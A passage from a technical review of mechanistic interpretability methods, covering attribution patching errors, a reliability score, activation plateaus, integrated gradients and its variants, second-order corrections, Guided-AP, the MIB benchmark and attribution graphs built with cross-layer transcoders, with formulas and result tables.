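Patching a neuron's input has the same measured effect as patching its output and involves the same later layers, so any difference in error comes from the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the error is 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. Most of the error for inputs therefore comes from the activation function directly after them, as we would expect from Kramár and colleagues' account.

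Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of component to patch. Zhang and Wang patched attention heads only at their outputs, so error could come only from the later layers, while Kramár and colleagues also patched queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues also attribute some error to the later layers, because when direct and indirect effects cancel, small errors there produce false negatives.

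Zhang and Wang did not patch queries or keys, and Kramár and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank components, not how large the errors are. The missing measurement is a comparison of the errors for a head's queries, keys and output on the same prompts, which would show how much the softmax contributes to them.

### A score for doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang's reliability score turns the quadratic term into a warning that researchers can compute without patching anything:

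R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

In the quadratic example, the score equals the last column of the table. A higher score means a less reliable estimate. Computing the score takes one more backward pass than computing the estimate.

The score R has no sign, so an R of 0.5 means that the measured effect may be about 1.5 times the estimate or about half of it. If R is above 1, the measured effect may even have the opposite sign. R also leaves out the remainder. Zhang and Wang prove that the ratio of error to estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α is the bound on the remainder divided by the size of the quadratic term and must be below 1.

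When the remainder is large, the score can be high enough to reveal a bad estimate but too low to reflect the size of the error. For the head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, the estimate was 0.174 and the measured effect was 0.765. The score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, but the error was 3.4 times the estimate. In the saturated attention example, the score is 4 and the error is about 44 times the estimate.

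Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. Its AUC for detecting bad estimates, those off by more than 50%, was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is chance. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision).

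By these figures, about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with 3% of those the score didn't flag. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high score mostly means the estimate needs checking.

The AUC of 0.70 doesn't quite fit the recall and precision, since a yes-or-no flag with the same recall and precision would have an AUC of 0.79. Unless the figures come from different calculations, the full score must order the estimates worse than chance within the flagged or unflagged group. In another test on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. The paper doesn't discuss this lower share, which may reflect a different mix of components, because neuron inputs have much larger errors than heads. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance how much checking the threshold will require.

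Zhang and Wang sorted the components into four groups by patch size or by measured effect. Outside the group with the smallest values, the score's AUC was much higher, above 0.97 in every model they tested. This suggests that most mistakes involve tiny patches or effects, which matter less in a search for important components.

### Where the smoothness assumption fails

To check the bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by measuring the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Where it failed, the curvature must have changed faster somewhere along the path than the three measurements showed. The bound was also loose, at a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 small and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

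Most of the failures in GPT-2 small were in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last. Zhang and Wang attribute the trend to the shorter path from later layers to the output, and the high value in the first layer to the embeddings, which fits Syed and colleagues' evidence on embedding edges. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend.

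The assumption also rules out functions with kinks or jumps, such as the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK functions in sparse autoencoders. If the metric is the activation of an inactive feature in a later layer, its slope and curvature are both zero, so the score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat any zero estimate as infinitely doubtful, but here that rule would flag the inactive features that stay off as well as the few that switch on.

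### Why whole layers are harder than heads

The estimates for the heads in an attention layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer, but the quadratic terms do not. For two heads with patch differences δ₁ and δ₂,

(δ₁ + δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ + δ₂) = δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + 2δ₁ᵀHδ₂

When all 12 heads in a layer are patched, the quadratic error has 12 terms for single heads and 132 cross terms. Suppose that each head has an estimate of 1 and a quadratic error of −0.05, and that all 12 patches point in the same direction. The estimate for the layer is 12 and its error is −0.05 × 12² = −7.2, so the error grows from 5% of the estimate for one head to 60% for the layer. If the cross terms cancelled, the error would stay at 5%.

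Zhang and Wang measured errors of 42% to 46% for the residual stream and whole MLP layers, about eight to eleven times the errors for attention heads in the same models. Nanda also found that the estimates were poor for the full residual stream, but good for whole attention layers.

The error depends on more than the size of the change, since Wulff and Cangelosi got opposite results for the same kind of component in two robot models. Errors for neuron inputs are nearly as large as those for the residual stream, even though each neuron input is a single number, because the activation function comes directly after it.

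The source of the replacement activation also affects the size of the patch. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7.4% when they replaced one token of the prompt with a random one. The error was 16.1% when the activation came from a different prompt and 18.3% when they set it to zero. Replacing one token would normally be the smallest of these changes, but the paper doesn't list the patch sizes. In Pythia-1B, replacing one token gave an error of 42.6%, compared with 13% to 14% for the other two methods. The paper describes this run as an outlier with unusually large patches.

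### Plateaus: small changes do little and larger ones do much

In several experiments, a model's output stayed almost constant while an activation changed, then shifted suddenly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's residual stream vector near the start of GPT-2 small without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with realistic statistics, the predictions began to change immediately. They suggest that the model corrects small errors because it stores many features in overlapping directions and would otherwise confuse them.

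Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the residual stream vector at the last token, after the first layer, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For prompts with dissimilar endings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the logits of the two likely next tokens followed a similar curve. For similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly.

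On a plateau, the slope in the base run is close to zero, so attribution patching would predict almost no effect from a swap that changes the output completely. This is an underestimate, whereas the initial slope of Syed and colleagues' concave curve was too steep and gave an overestimate. The near-linear curves for similar prompts support Nanda's reason for using closely matched pairs.

Janiak and colleagues found that the jumps became sharper with model size and training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, so matched prompts may help less in larger models. The researchers saw plateaus in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

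All of these experiments changed the whole residual stream vector at one position, which is the hardest kind of component for a linear estimate. Patching a single head may be too small a change to leave the plateau, in which case the effect is small and the near-zero estimate is correct. But several such patches together could cross the plateau's edge, and the sum of their estimates would miss the jump.

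Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, studied what causes the flat stretches, or plateaus, in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant or removing layer normalisation made little difference. These results support Zhang and Wang's emphasis on the later layers, at least for changes to the residual stream, and suggest that softmax saturation is not the main cause of the plateaus.

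The softmax also has flat regions, however. *Whose Effect Is It?* calculates that a small attention weight w becomes large only when its score rises by about ln(1/w), which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025. It found that swapping a whole activation between prompts did not raise the score that much, although interventions along a learned direction could.

Whether a patch leaves a plateau depends on its direction as well as its length. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations towards different directions and recorded the angle at which the later layers responded strongly. By one measure, the most sensitive directions produced about 70 times as much change as the least sensitive.

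They then tested mixtures of two directions and fitted the response with the formula

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where x₁ and x₂ are the parts of the patch along the two directions and the weights measure their sensitivity. If p is 2, this is a quadratic expression like δᵀHδ. The fitted p was close to 2 for random directions but about 2.3 for directions that separate two concepts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A quadratic term therefore can't fully describe how the model responds to the directions that researchers care about most. The departure is small, though. With p at 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone to get the same response.

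Plateaus also depend on starting from a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found that these lack plateaus like those around real activations. A gradient taken at an artificial activation may therefore poorly predict how the model responds to a patch in a normal run. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the autoencoder's error term, so that their base activation is the model's own.

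The reliability score uses only derivatives from the base run, so it can't show how far away a jump is. Suppose the attention gap falls by 8 in each of two heads, from 6 to −2 in the first and from 12 to 4 in the second. The score is 4 for both, but the error is about 44 times the estimate in the first head and about 365 times in the second. Detecting the jump requires at least one measurement away from the base activation.

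## Which corrections bring the estimates closer, and at what cost?

A jump further along the patch doesn't show up in the base run's gradient, so most corrections use information from beyond that point, which takes extra compute. Patching one component exactly takes only one forward pass, so a correction saves compute only if it improves many estimates at once.

### Averaging the gradient along the patch

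Integrated gradients replaces the slope in the base run with the average slope on the straight path from the base activation to the source activation. For a single component, this average gives the measured effect exactly. At each point on the path the metric changes at the rate δ · ∇M, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus these changes add up to the total:

M(a′) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇M(a + tδ) dt

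Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at several points. In the earlier example, M = 2a − 0.5a², the slope rises steadily from 1 to 2 as a falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 1.5 and the estimate is −1.5, the same as the measured effect. In the saturated attention example, the attention weight falls by 0.878 when the gap between scores drops from 6 to −2. The gradient in the base run predicts a fall of 0.020. Averaging the gradients at the midpoints of four equal steps predicts 0.890, and using eight steps predicts 0.882.

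The theorem fails if the function jumps. In the earlier example of a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2, raising the score from 1.9 to 3.4 raised the activation from 0 to 3.4. The slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrated gradients converges to a rise of 1.4 as it uses more points. Adding points doesn't recover the remaining rise of 2, which comes from the jump and equals the threshold.

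The main drawback of integrated gradients on single components is the compute. Each component needs its own path, and each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten points each, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. The method is therefore useful for checking other methods, but it can't replace patching.

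### Moving every component at once

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this expense by moving all the components together. Their method, EAP-IG, combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score of edge u → v = (change in u's output) · (average gradient at v's input over the m blends)

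The same m backward passes score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues use five blends. On the three tasks where they varied the number, three blends gave good circuits but two did not.

These scores don't converge to the effects of single edges, because each gradient comes from a run in which everything else has changed too. For example, suppose the blended path moves both inputs of the AND gate M = ab and the OR gate M = a + b − ab from 1 to 0 together. For the AND gate, the slope with respect to a is b, which falls from 1 to 0 along the path. For the OR gate, it is 1 − b, which rises from 0 to 1. Both slopes average ½, but changing a alone, with b held at 1, lowers M by 1 in the AND gate and leaves it unchanged in the OR gate.

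| | Measured effect of patching one input | Integrated gradients, one input moving | Integrated gradients, both moving | Measured effect of patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Moving both inputs together splits their joint effect between them. The two scores add up to the correct total, but neither matches the effect of patching its input alone.

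Hanna and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on six tasks and compared the measured effects with the scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) and from EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, but a worse rank correlation over all edges. EAP-IG's top-ranked edges generally matched the most important edges better than EAP's did, but only for about the top 50.

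Still, EAP-IG found better circuits. Hanna and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they replace the activations on all other edges with those from the contrasting prompt. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from plain edge attribution patching recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found. EAP-IG also works with metrics that measure distance from the base run's own predictions, because the gradient of these metrics is nonzero on a blended prompt, even though it is zero in the base run.

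Much of the gain comes from including the gradient at the far end of the path. Hanna and colleagues also averaged just two gradients, one from each prompt, without any blends of the two, and this did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

### Avoiding the flat parts of the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that much of a straight path can lie in saturated regions. For one edge on indirect object identification, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method builds the path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output it would have with the source activation. It then averages the gradients at the points visited and multiplies the average by the patch difference.

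They kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges and compared the resulting circuits:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object identification | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

These results show that EAP-GP finds better circuits, but there is no reason to expect it to estimate single effects better. The flat parts of a straight path belong in the average because the metric does not change there. In the saturated attention example, averaging the slope only over gaps between 2 and −2, where the curve is steep, would predict that the weight falls by 1.52, although no weight can fall by more than 1. Along a bent path, the correct integral also multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, whereas EAP-GP multiplies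 the average gradient by the overall patch difference.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs using a special rule for each type of layer. The estimate is still the patch difference multiplied by one vector, and it takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching.

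RelP treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant, and it halves the gradient where an MLP layer multiplies two quantities together. Both rules are close to changes that GIM makes. RelP's rule for the neurons' activation function is different. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, which replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. At an input of 1, the slope is 1.083 and the ratio is 0.841.

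| Neuron's input changes from 1 to | Measured change in output | Predicted by slope | Predicted by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 2 | +1.113 | +1.083 | +0.841 |

The ratio is exact for a patch that sets the input to zero but less accurate than the slope for a patch that doubles it. Only experiments can show whether the rule helps with the patches researchers make.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared plain attribution patching (AtP) with RelP on indirect object identification, using 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects.

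| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
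| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP helps most on the residual stream and the MLP outputs, where plain attribution patching does badly. Its estimates for attention outputs improve less, and in GPT-2 small they get slightly worse. Relevance propagation also has a rule for attention, which holds the attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, RelP does better than the plain method but reaches only 0.55 to 0.62.

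These correlations come from a single task and don't show whether the estimates are the right size, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged. RelP's biggest gains are also on components that are easy to patch exactly. GPT-2 large has 36 MLP layers, so patching each one at each position of a 20-token prompt takes 720 forward passes.

Speed matters more for features, because a model has so many of them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to build circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points per path, which needs about ten times as many passes.

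### Adding the curvature term

Instead of sampling more points, a researcher can compute the quadratic term that attribution patching drops. Zhang and Wang do this with a Hessian-vector product, which gives Hδ without building the Hessian H. For a residual stream vector in GPT-2 small, H would have 589,824 entries. The one-step correction works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and compute the patch difference δ = a′ − a.
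2. Run a backward pass from the metric in the base run to get the gradient g, and keep a record of the calculation.
3. Compute the number g · δ, and run another backward pass from that number with δ held constant. The result is Hδ.
4. Return g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ.

What remains is the error from changes in curvature along the path, which is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. For a large patch this can still be a big error, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into K steps:

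1. Set s = δ/K and start the total at zero.
2. Move the activation to the start of the next step and run the model from there.
3. Compute the gradient g and the product Hs at that point, and add g · s + ½ s · Hs to the total.
4. Repeat until all K steps are done, and return the total.

Each step is 1/K the length of the whole patch, so its error bound is 1/K³ as large. The errors of the K steps add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

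A single step can be risky, as the attention example shows. The table gives the size of the change in weight that each method predicts, when the true change is 0.878 in either direction. Each step of the correction takes two backward passes, and each point of integrated gradients takes one.

| Backward passes | Integrated gradients, either direction | Correction, gap 6 to −2 | Correction, gap −2 to 6 |
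|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.071 | 0.098 | 3.399 |
| 4 | 0.890 | 1.089 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.882 | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| 16 | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.890 |

When the gap starts at −2, the plain gradient's estimate is only 4% off, but a single second-order step gives an estimate nearly four times the true effect. The curve bends sharply upwards at that point, and the second-order step assumes that it keeps bending that way over the whole change.

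### What the correction achieved

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task, using their error measure for the five most important heads. Without correction, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. Some of the results are:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
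| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, number comparison | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The correction works best on indirect object identification, where the prompts differ by a swapped name. In GPT-2, five steps cut the error to a sixth of its uncorrected value. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for the Taylor expansion to be accurate. Five steps brought the error below its uncorrected value.

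Better estimates also improved the rankings. On the number-comparison task in GPT-2, using five steps raised the share of the top five heads correctly identified from 70.1% to 83.2%. The layer 4 head that ranks 7th by measured effect moved from 27th under the plain method to 12th after one step. Its estimate rose from 0.174 to 0.404, still about half of its measured effect of 0.765.

The correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neuron inputs, but by only 2% to 7% for neuron outputs. Zhang and Wang explain the small gain on neuron outputs by saying that the metric is already nearly linear in them. But the errors for neuron outputs were 4% to 6% before the correction, and most of that error remained, so it can't come mainly from the quadratic term.

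### The errors that remain on factual prompts

Neither the correction nor integrated gradients helps much with the five most important heads on factual prompts. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang use the fundamental theorem of calculus to argue that integrated gradients recovers a head's exact patching effect when only that head changes, so they treat it as the limit of achievable accuracy. If the argument applies, the error should approach zero as the number of integration points grows, but with ten points it is between 32% and 64% on factual prompts.

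Zhang and Wang don't explain this, but their appendices contain some clues. Adding points doesn't always reduce the error. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, it was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. On factual prompts, integrated gradients and the five-step correction sample the path differently, yet their errors differ by at most half a percentage point. This suggests that both methods converge to nearly the same wrong values.

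The error could come from a jump so narrow that both methods step over it, or from a mismatch between the change the methods integrate and the change patching makes. According to the same appendix, moving all heads together does not measure each head's own effect, and a calculation that did this would converge to wrong values however many points it used. But Zhang and Wang say their version of integrated gradients moves one head at a time, so moving heads together would explain the error only if their code differs from the description.

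### When a correction costs more than the experiment

The quadratic term for one component depends on that component's part of the Hessian, so each component needs its own Hessian-vector product, even though one forward pass would measure the component's effect exactly. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes the product for all components together and then extracts each one's part. They report that with this shortcut, the correction takes only 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching in Pythia-410M.

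However, each part then includes the component's interactions with every other component that changes. In the AND gate with both inputs falling from 1 to 0, the shortcut changes each estimate from −1, which was already exact, to −0.5. Integrated gradients also gives −0.5 when both inputs move. Zhang and Wang may not have used the shortcut for all their accuracy results, since they describe the edge scores in one later test as isolated.

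Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both Zhang and Wang, later timed the corrections on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, and every method except the first and last gave special treatment to only 256 of them. These are the results for indirect object identification:

| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
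| One-step correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 73.76 |
| Four-step correction | 1.314% | 131.52 |
| Patching the largest estimates exactly | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

Applying the four-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. For a list of doubtful estimates, such as those flagged by the reliability score, patching the components is faster and more accurate than correcting the estimates.

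### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact patches of some components to improve the estimates for the others. It can do this because the errors within a prompt tend to have the same sign. Suppose that five unpatched neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, whose absolute values add up to 0.13. Adding 0.03 to every estimate reduces that total to 0.06.

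To find the shift, the method ranks the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and draws eight neurons at random from each. It patches these 64 neurons and adds the median of their errors to the estimate of every neuron it leaves unpatched. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

A fair baseline for Guided-AP is to spend the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates. Relative to that baseline, Guided-AP reduced the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on indirect object identification, 26% on factual prompts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. It reduced the error by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

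The sample of neurons needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues computed the shift from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error on indirect object identification was 1.93 times the error with no shift. This is because the errors for those neurons are not typical of the rest.

Some of the shared error is probably numerical. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the model's final scores in higher precision, the improvement in Gemma shrank from 17–26% to 10–23%. Guided-AP also helps little in a search for the most important neurons, because patching the neurons with the largest estimates already finds nearly all of the top ten. It mainly improves the thousands of smaller estimates.

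Another version of Guided-AP corrects for errors that recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and calculated the average error in the estimates for each measured head. They then added this error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in one Qwen model and 79% in the other.

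These percentages can't be compared with the gains within a prompt, because their baseline is uncorrected attribution patching. Learning the correction also takes compute, and in the cases where it helps, it makes up for that compute only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses with fewer prompts, patching the components with the largest estimates is a better use of compute.

The correction can also make the estimates worse. It reduces the error of an average only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is bias from how they chose the heads. They picked which head to patch on each prompt by the size of its estimate, so the measured errors may not have represented the head's usual error.

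### Accurate single effects and working circuits

Most of these tests compare each estimate with the effect of patching one component. To find a circuit, researchers need a set of edges that keeps working when they change all the other edges together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. GIM did well on this benchmark.

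MIB builds circuits of increasing size from a method's scores and measures the faithfulness of each one. If F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges may outperform the whole model. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, so lower is better.

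Zhang and Wang ran their five-step correction on six of the benchmark's settings, with these CPR scores:

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 |
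| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 |

The five-step correction had the best CPR and CMD of the three methods in every setting except indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B. Edin and colleagues report that exact single-edge effects scored 1.21 and 0.85 on the two Qwen tests. If the two sets of results are comparable, the correction beat the exact effects on both tests, so its advantage there can't come from estimating those effects more accurately.

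Redundant components are a likely reason, as they were for GIM's good results. Both inputs of an OR gate get exact scores of zero and are left out of the circuit, whereas EAP-IG gives each input half of their joint effect and keeps both. But joint scores aren't always better. Hanna and colleagues found that on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits built from exact effects quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 with the same metric.

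Finding the right components doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent circuit for the Greater-Than task reached 51%. Missing a single edge can break a circuit, as with the edge to the first MLP layer in subject-verb agreement.

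Methods designed for speed can also do well on MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP's coefficients within the benchmark's two best attribution methods on Llama 3.1 models. RelP worked well for edges between large components as well as for small features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and removing components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective in a competition based on MIB.

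## How well do attribution graphs predict interventions made with the same parts frozen?

Most of the corrections so far try to make a linear estimate account for the network's nonlinearity. To make attribution graphs, researchers instead build a substitute for the network with most of the nonlinear steps removed, so that linear attributions between its features are exact. They then have to test whether the substitute responds to interventions as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran the most detailed tests of it.

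### Building the substitute

The substitute for the MLP layers is a transcoder, which reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output as a weighted sum of features. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites one activation vector, whereas a transcoder stands in for the computation itself. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

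ŷ_ℓ = Σ a_s · d_s,ℓ, summed over all features s in layers up to ℓ

where a_s is the feature's activation and d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ. The activation is a JumpReLU function of the pre-activation, the dot product between the residual stream and the feature's learned input vector, e_s.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

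These errors compound when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. On prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the version with replaced layers gave the same top token only half the time.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position as a constant, and they fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions.

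By construction, this model exactly reproduces all of the real model's activations and logits on the original prompt. This match is therefore not evidence that the two models would respond to a change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation.

### Why the edges add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

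A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ→t · e_t

The sum runs over the layers from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. J is a matrix of slopes (a Jacobian) that gives how much a change in the residual stream after layer ℓ, at the source's token, changes the input the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators held constant, so it includes only effects that pass through the residual stream and the heads' fixed transfers between tokens. One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges.

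The formula multiplies an activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does for an ablation, with the sign reversed. Here, however, there is no curvature to ignore between the source and the target's pre-activation. Each MLP output in the residual stream is now a sum of feature contributions and an error term. A head with fixed attention weights only averages and multiplies by fixed matrices, and normalisation only subtracts a mean and divides by a constant. Each contribution therefore passes through separately, and the target's pre-activation is

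h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at an earlier token, and one head carries it to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.6. At an attention weight of 1, each unit of the feature would add 0.5 to the target's pre-activation, so the edge is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. If the target also receives 1.5 from a token embedding and −0.4 from an error term, its pre-activation is 2.3. Ablating the feature lowers it to 1.1, and the target stays active only if that exceeds its threshold.

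*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured how well the sum holds in practice, using graphs for 86 features of FLUX.1, an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. In its version, the edges sum to the pre-activation minus a constant from the bias terms. Dropping the smallest edges left a median gap between the two of 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features. Pruning the graphs to a readable size raised these gaps to 10.9% and 8.3%.

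The make-up of the sum matters more for prediction. In the pruned graphs, features supplied an average of 84% of the total for text targets but only 46% for image targets, where error terms supplied 30%. An error term has no incoming edges, so a graph can't predict how it would change if an earlier feature changed. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, and the graph can't show where the refusal came from.

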